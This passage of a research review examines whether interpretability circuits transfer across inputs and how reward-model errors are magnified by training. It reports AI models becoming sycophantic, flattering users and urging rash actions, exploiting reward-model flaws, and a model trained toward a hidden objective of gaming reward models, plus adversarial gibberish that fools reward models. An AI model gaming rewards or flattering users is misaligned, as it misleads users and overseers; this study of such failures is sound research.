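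Liu's proposed test would begin by finding groups of neurons that are more active on rare pairs, then use activation patching to check whether they affect the score. Higher activity alone wouldn't show that rare pairs have their own circuits, because the network might use the same neurons for common pairs and activate them more strongly on rare ones. If rare pairs do have their own circuits, switching those neurons off should change the margins on rare pairs and leave those on common pairs almost unchanged. Switching off other neurons with the same overall effect on the scores shouldn't produce the same difference between rare and common pairs.

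## Whether mechanisms found on convenient inputs carry over in other networks

Sun and colleagues found formatting features that raised accuracy on easy pairs and lowered it on hard ones, so at least one mechanism in reward models operates on both. But they found those features using examples made to find them. Researchers have rarely tested whether a mechanism found on clear preference pairs also operates on hard ones. They have run similar tests on image classifiers and ordinary language models, mostly with tasks that have a short, correct answer.

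### Extreme images and ordinary ones

An early warning came from vision research. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand individual units in image-recognition networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the new images were also extreme, people chose correctly about 80% of the time across nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing.

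The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme new images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit. A high score on the easy test didn't guarantee a high score on the harder ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that each unit's activity had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. They found no sign that moderately activating images involve a different kind of behaviour that the extreme examples couldn't be expected to explain.

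The result matters for reward models because researchers name sparse autoencoder features in much the same way. A name that fits the strongest examples may poorly describe what the feature does at moderate activity. But the experiment measured people's predictions, not the network's computation. Even if a unit responds to the same thing in every image, less extreme images are harder to tell apart because the unit's responses to them differ less.

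### Where known circuits fail

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. The best-known one is in GPT-2 small and handles the two-name task from *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In a typical sentence, John and Mary go to a store, John is named again as the giver of a drink, and the network should supply "Mary" as the recipient. To check a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and compare the output with the full network's, usually averaged over many sentences.

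An average can hide bad failures, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the worst cases in three published circuits. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied replacement activity for the parts outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full network's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

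| Circuit's task | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Completing the description of a Python function | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The sentences on which the name circuit did worst often mentioned a kiss or a necklace. The researchers hypothesize that romantic contexts may activate parts of the network outside the circuit. The year circuit held up much better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

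This test is stricter than the one the name circuit originally passed, which compared only the scores of the two names. The replacement inputs also differed more from the original sentences than in earlier work, which may explain why even the average divergence is high. Still, the failures occurred on harmless sentences from the circuit's own task, and a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the pattern.

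uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many inputs such a search needs. With 1,049 random inputs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way. A thousand clear preference pairs would therefore give no bound on a circuit's errors for hard pairs that a filter had removed.

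### Different templates, different circuits

Rewording a sentence can change which circuit researchers find. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The book on the table is". The sentences followed several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

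They found similar patterns on two other tasks and in another small model. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every possible template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the name task also clustered by prompt format under a different tracing method.

If reward models work this way, a circuit found on short factual questions might not apply to the same facts in a long conversation. But most of this evidence is about which connections the circuits contain. Wu and colleagues did not systematically test whether a circuit from one template works on another. In one case they report, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

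*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found evidence of reuse. On average, 73% of the attention heads associated with a task were the same under two styles of prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs in both. This finding and the findings on templates could both be true, because a network could reuse the same heads but connect them differently.

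### A circuit that outperformed its network

The name circuit has also worked on inputs where the simple procedure its discoverers described should have failed. In that procedure, the network finds the names in the sentence, rules out the repeated one and gives the name that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the example, so that both names were repeated. In another variant, Mary appeared three times. The procedure gives no clear answer in the first case, and in the second it should favour John if it rules out the most repeated name.

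The table shows the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name, which works like a reward model's margin.

| Sentence | Full network | Original circuit | Circuit found on these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Both names repeated | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the last kind of sentence, the original circuit did better than the network it was supposed to explain, with a margin that corresponds to a 96% preference for Mary, compared with 77% for the network.

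Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. Disabling everything outside the circuit kept the later mentions of Mary from reaching the heads that detect repeated names. Only the second "John" still reached them, so the circuit ruled out John every time. The full network lacks this advantage because the later mentions of Mary reach those heads too.

They then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits contained all 26 of the original circuit's components and all 110 of its connections, plus 10 extra connections for the first variant and 20 for the second. The extra connections lowered the margin, bringing it closer to the full network's. This search is better evidence that the mechanism carries over than the original circuit's high scores, which came from a side effect.

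The same mistake would be easy to make with a reward model. A circuit found on clear pairs might rank conflict pairs correctly more often than the full model does, which would look like a success. But the circuit could be more accurate because it leaves out the parts that cause the model's errors. Researchers who want to explain a reward model should therefore check whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

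### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. It uses a copying task with no meaning to interpret. The network reads five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then sees the first five again and must give the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the network's training data, and matched the words for length.

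They ran the task on five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used four frequency bands and a control set that sampled words according to their natural frequency. For each model and condition, they drew three new datasets and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The search tested connections one at a time and removed those that barely affected the network's predictions.

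Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger. These results could suggest specialisation, but the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Repeating the search within a band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band.

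Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the effect of the differences by taking the connections that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found in only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band.

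Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. Only 1–2% of the connections found in a single band appeared in all three searches of that band, so most were probably found by chance.

In a third test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers replaced the network's internal state at the final word with its state from a different example. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other example's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two examples came from the same frequency band.

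All these tests might have missed a real difference, so the researchers built networks that had one. They trained ten small networks on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one rule, the network had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, switching off the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while switching off the other blocks in those layers damaged the memorised rule but not copying.

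The same methods easily found the difference in these six networks. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, again found different structures that mostly transferred.

The choice of test also affected a circuit's measured accuracy. A common method keeps every outgoing connection from each part in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly complete. Tools that patch whole blocks of a reward model are similarly coarse.

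The study is strong evidence against inferring separate mechanisms from separate circuits. It is weaker evidence that reward models process clear and hard pairs the same way, because rare words weren't hard for most of these networks. The four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest was right only 30% of the time on the rarest band in the main study and 67% on the most common. It also had the lowest rate of transfer, 81%, although the researchers suspect noisier searches were the reason.

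### When circuits carry over in one direction

A circuit found on easy inputs may be incomplete even when harder inputs use the same mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and including most of the common-word circuits. On subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

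Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also found one-way transfer most often in a broader study, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made several versions of four tasks, varying the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, and compared pairs of versions in three language models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 comparisons, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7.

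Circuits sometimes did much worse on inputs unlike those they were found on. In one task, the network reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a particular box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first box reproduced 93% of the full network's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. In an addition example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round.

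These results give more reason to doubt that clear pairs are enough, but they don't establish how many mechanisms the networks have. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to allow for chance, which doesn't show how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search. Some of the one-way failures may come from incomplete circuits for a shared mechanism.

Their data also show that knowing the overlap would hardly help predict whether a circuit transfers. The median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred in both directions, 0.55 when they transferred in one and 0.45 when they transferred in neither.

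Mixing easy and hard examples doesn't solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mix of additions and box questions, and the circuit they found reproduced 92% of the network's preference on the additions and 70% on the box questions. But a circuit found on either task alone did very badly on the other, and the mixed circuit had just combined connections from both. A reward-model circuit that works on a mixture of clear and hard pairs could likewise contain two mechanisms.

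### From digits to words

Arithmetic is a closer parallel to reward models, because language models succeed on one format and often fail on another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

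To find the parts that each model used, the researchers paired every problem with a version with the signs reversed, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the original problem over its answer to the reversed one. The top 1% of units on the digit problems formed the "numeric circuit". Because the measure used the model's own answers, they could also apply it to problems the model got wrong.

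The overlap between the numeric circuit and the circuit for words was 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian, the same order as the accuracies. All three are well above the overlap of about 0.005 expected between two random selections of 1% of the units.

The numeric circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. In English, use of the circuit correlated positively with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Answers were almost always wrong when a model hardly used the circuit, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it used the circuit heavily. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the pattern by patching the circuit's activity directly. The patch's effect correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language.

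This supports starting with easy examples, but digit problems worked well mainly because the model solved so many of them. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers built one numeric circuit from digit problems the model had solved and another from ones it had failed. The first circuit's correlations with success in the three languages were between 0.30 and 0.38, and the second's were between −0.05 and 0.11. When they chose problems so that the model solved 80% in each format, a circuit from any format could predict success in any other.

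A similar study of reward models could find a circuit on pairs that the model ranks correctly and then measure how much the model uses it on hidden-difference pairs. Low use might identify errors that the margin doesn't. In the arithmetic study, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty predicted success as well as the circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. But Afsharrad and colleagues found that reward models can be very confident when they are wrong, so uncertainty may be less useful for predicting their errors.

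The method can show that a model isn't using the parts that usually produce right answers, but it can't show what produces a wrong one. This limit matters more for conflict pairs, where a reward model might use its correctness circuit fully and still choose the wrong answer because a preference for formatting outweighs it.

### What a transfer test needs

Comparing two diagrams of a reward model, one from clear pairs and one from hard pairs, would therefore reveal little about whether the model uses the same mechanism on both. The diagrams could differ because the search is unstable. They could also contain the same parts doing different things, since *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes attention heads whose signals depend on the order of the names. Researchers need to run each circuit on both kinds of pair, and to repeat the search within each kind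 to measure how much circuits vary even when the kind of pair stays the same. A control like the two-rule networks would show whether the test can detect separate mechanisms.

Small margins distort relative measures of a circuit's success, just as they distort patching effects. Suppose the reward model's margin on a close pair is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.4. The circuit is off by only 0.3 points, but that is an error of 300%. On a clear pair with margins of 6 and 5, it is off by a full point, but the error is only 17%. Wu and colleagues found that the sentences with the worst relative errors were usually those on which the full network's response was close to zero, and that the absolute errors on those sentences tended to be smaller.

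All the tasks in these experiments have right answers (Mary received the drink, and 44 + 22 is 66), which is the main way they differ from the judgments in question for reward models. The evidence applies most directly to hidden-difference pairs and many conflict pairs, which also have a right answer, although a reward model must score whole paragraphs instead of predicting a word or a number.

Contested pairs have no such answer. Researchers can still test whether a circuit from clear pairs reproduces the reward model's margin on the two replies about the father with dementia, because that test compares the circuit only with the model. But they can't select contested pairs that the model "got right", as was done with the problems in the arithmetic study. The nearest substitute would be pairs on which the margin matches the division of votes. If the circuit did reproduce a margin of 2 in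 favour of comforting the father, researchers would know that the model had processed this pair like an ordinary clear one, but they still wouldn't know whether it should have done so.

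## Where reward models fail when systems are trained against them

In a transfer test, researchers choose the network's inputs. Developers who train a language model against a reward model have less control, because training changes the answers the language model writes. The language model writes more of whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates. An error that is barely noticeable on a fixed set of pairs can therefore come to affect most of the language model's answers.

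The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the best-known finding on these failures, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, can eventually lower the language model's quality as judged by a stronger reward model. The finding doesn't show which of the imperfect reward model's errors cause the decline. They could involve contested pairs, subtle mistakes, or strange answers of a kind that no rater ever saw.

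### How selection magnifies rare errors

Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from a language model has a serious flaw, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs would include exactly one flawed answer, so a test with 1,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs. But best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring answer, so it would select a flawed answer whenever one appears. This would happen for 6.2% of prompts with 64 answers per prompt, and for 63% with 1,000.

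Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a general limit on this effect. Best-of-N can't return any answer more than N times as often as the language model writes it. If the reward model misorders 0.5% of random pairs, it can therefore misorder up to 32% of comparisons between a winner from 64 answers and an ordinary answer. They also prove that best-of-N is close to the best possible method for win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, if the developer picks a suitable N.

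However, a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average quality, because the few misjudged answers may be much worse than the rest. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to high-stakes failures.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the trained model gives answer $y$ the probability

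$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the score, and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta = 1$, the flawed answers' share rises from 0.1% to 2% if they score 3 points above all the others, and to 52% if they score 7 points above. The size of an error therefore matters as much as its frequency, but ordinary accuracy does not measure size.

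### Errors among the top-scoring answers

Whether best-of-N goes wrong depends on the quality of the answers with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $V(N)$ is the average quality of the chosen answer and $Q(u)$ is the average quality of answers whose score is at percentile $u$ for their prompt. At N = 64, nearly half of the weight falls on the top 1% of scores. Quality can decline as N grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and a fall within the top 0.1% has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

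Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all on Python programming. With Starling-7B, one of the six, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 solved 16.5 percentage points fewer problems than choosing at random. With Nemotron-340B, it solved 7.6 points fewer.

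The wrong programs that scored highly looked polished. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. Pairing one of these with a working program makes a hidden-difference pair. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations, so they don't establish that the polish raised the scores.

These six reward models were also bad at judging code in general, ranking only 39% to 54% of programming pairs correctly. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have revealed the problem. Low accuracy predicted about as well as the new measure where a limit on N would help. The programming results are good evidence of hidden-difference failures, but they don't show an otherwise accurate reward model failing only at the top of its range.

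In a separate test on mathematics, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem. Given the question and answer in the usual format, none of them had a statistically clear decline as N, the number of answers to choose from, grew. But best-of-N can only choose among answers the language model already writes, whereas training can move the model towards answers it would almost never have written before.

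### Agreement with a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues use this framework to explain sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the original model's answers agree with the belief, the share after training is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When optimisation is weak, this reduces to comparing the average scores of the two groups.

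If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, training with $\beta = 1$ raises an agreement rate of 20% to 40%, but a rate of 1% to only 2.7%. The same reward gap therefore has the largest effect on questions where the original model often gives both kinds of answer.

Under strong optimisation, training can shift behaviour in the opposite direction from the average gap. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, and that agreeing answers score 0 except for one in 100, which scores 8. The reward model then ranks 99% of the pairs correctly and gives correcting answers the higher average. If the language model starts out agreeing half the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers agreement slightly, to 48%. Training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 92%, because the rare answer that scores 8 outweighs all the others. A researcher who studied this reward model's scores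 on typical pairs would conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

To find out how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

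That result follows partly from the method, since choosing the highest-scoring answers favours whichever group scores higher. It is still informative, because they had measured the gap on answers from a different language model. The main weakness is that they instructed the model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

A reward model trained on raters who like agreement can predict their votes accurately and still reward falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap has the same sign as the raters' average preference for agreement, measured in log odds. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone with a misconception may favour answers that share it.

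Most of these pairs aren't contested, because informed judges would agree that the belief is false, but votes could still split if some raters share the misconception.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a rare account of a similar failure in a deployed system. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

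OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

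OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model based on the users' response.

The case suggests that a reward signal can be accurate about what it measures and still do harm when developers give it too much weight. A thumbs-up may accurately show that someone liked an answer, but it comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy under that arrangement. The trial with users couldn't provide an independent check, because it also measured whether people liked the answers.

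Most people would object to an answer that urges a distressed user to act rashly, at least after seeing the consequences. People disagree about how far a chatbot should validate someone's feelings, which may partly explain why users and testers reacted differently. OpenAI published no scores for individual answers and didn't separate the effects of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much clear-cut and contested pairs each contributed.

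### Accurate judges that trained worse writers

Creative writing is a better place to look for failures on close and contested pairs, since readers can reasonably prefer different stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large language model to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It chose correctly on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used it as the standard for the rest of the study. They then trained smaller models to reproduce its choices, some answering immediately and others reasoning first.

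The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, by the same standard. Their average advantage, measured at each writer's best point, was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. In five of the eight, the advantage was too large to be explained by chance variation in the recorded comparisons.

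The pattern also appeared within a single judge's training run. A reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better writer. Accuracy was still useful up to a point, since larger judges generally trained better writers. But the test pairs contained stories by people, while judges used to train a writer had to compare stories by a language model that was changing in response to their verdicts.

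This is good evidence that a reward model's test accuracy doesn't determine how useful it will be in training. The ranking is less certain. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. The standard was itself a model that gave immediate verdicts, which could have favoured writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story by the immediate judges' writer 42 times, close to an even split.

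The study also doesn't show that disagreement between readers caused the problem. The standard gives one verdict per pair, and a Reddit vote total doesn't record whether readers were divided or indifferent.

### Failures that no single pair reveals

In one of the successful runs, 94% of the trained model's stories began with the same line. A judge comparing two stories with the same opening has no reason to mark either one down for it. The problem is noticeable only when someone reads many stories together.

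OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the same difficulty in ChatGPT, which had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in "Nerdy" answers as in the rest.

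One mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and a rater might reasonably choose the version with it or the one without. A small error on such close pairs seems not to matter, but during training the same error added up over many answers. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data. The investigators found the cause by comparing scores for answers with and without the words, which they could do because users and staff had already noticed the goblins.

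### Answers that no reader would defend

Some failures are obvious without careful reading. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models to search for poor answers that leading reward models would overrate, and found answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle.

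Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used optimisation to find meaningless text that scored 43.8 on average with the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5. Random text averaged −3.4, so the model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar, and a researcher who tried a few nonsensical answers would probably find nothing wrong.

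Both teams were looking for failures, and ordinary training may seldom reach them. In one experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model for three times as long as was best for quality. On new prompts, this produced a misjudged pair only 7.6% of the time. In only 1.3% of cases, the reward model gave an above-average score to an answer that a stronger reward model placed among the very worst.

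Yet adding about 1,000 of the deliberately found answers to the training data, labelled as rejected, let developers train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before quality suffered. This shouldn't have helped so much if ordinary training never produced anything like these answers. Ordinary training may drift towards milder versions of the same faults, or the extra examples may have improved the reward model more generally.

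Bukharin and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same data from different random starts and measured how far their scores differed. On ordinary answers, the size of this difference had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On the unusual answers they had deliberately searched for, the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreements went with worse answers. Comparing two reward models may therefore help detect unusual answers without helping much on ordinary hard pairs.

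### Sorting the failures

| Where the failure falls | Example | Evidence that reward models make the error | Evidence that training or selection magnifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | How far to validate a user's feelings | Moderate: large margins on pairs that divide raters | Weak: the deployed case is mixed, and the story experiment had one verdict per pair |
| Hidden-difference pairs | Polished programs that don't work | Strong | Moderate: six of 13 reward models under best-of-N, all on code |
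| Pairs with an error anyone would notice | Gibberish scored above a good answer | Strong when researchers search for it | Mixed: ordinary training seldom reached the worst cases, but training on them delayed the decline |

Agreement with a false belief can belong in either of the last two rows. Anyone can reject the claim that the Earth is flat, but a wrong date or faulty calculation may take checking. The evidence that selection magnifies this failure is stronger than the evidence for contested pairs, because Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap and then observed the change in behaviour.

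On this evidence, the failures that matter in use don't occur mainly on contested pairs. That may be because factual errors are easier to measure than failures of judgement, which would be another streetlight effect. To test the first row properly, researchers would need to collect many votes on pairs of answers before and after training, and check whether the trained model moves towards one side of a question that still divides people.

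The last row complicates the worry about clear pairs, because gibberish against a good answer is itself a clear pair. Researchers miss such pairs because preference datasets contain few gibberish answers, or because a filter for large positive margins removes the pairs. To fill this gap, researchers would have to collect answers that a language model writes after training against the reward model and have people judge those answers, since adding contested pairs to a study wouldn't fill it.

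### An audit of a model trained on invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find the effects of reward model errors without knowing what to look for. The researchers invented 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on documents describing these biases as real, then rewarded it for acting on 47 of them. It also began to act on the other five, so a language model that has read about a reward model's errors can learn to exploit some that it was never rewarded for exploiting.

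Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its training data discovered its hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. The fourth team, which could only send it prompts, did not. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents that revealed the objective, but Marks and colleagues later concluded that a simpler search of the data for text with similar meaning could have found them too. Other uses of sparse autoencoders outperformed that search.

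The exercise was more realistic than a test where researchers already know the bias, but finding the objective may have been unusually easy because the documents stated the biases outright. The teams also examined the language model, not a reward model, so the audit is evidence that interpretability can help trace the effects of reward model errors after training. It doesn't test whether someone could have found those errors beforehand by studying preference pairs.
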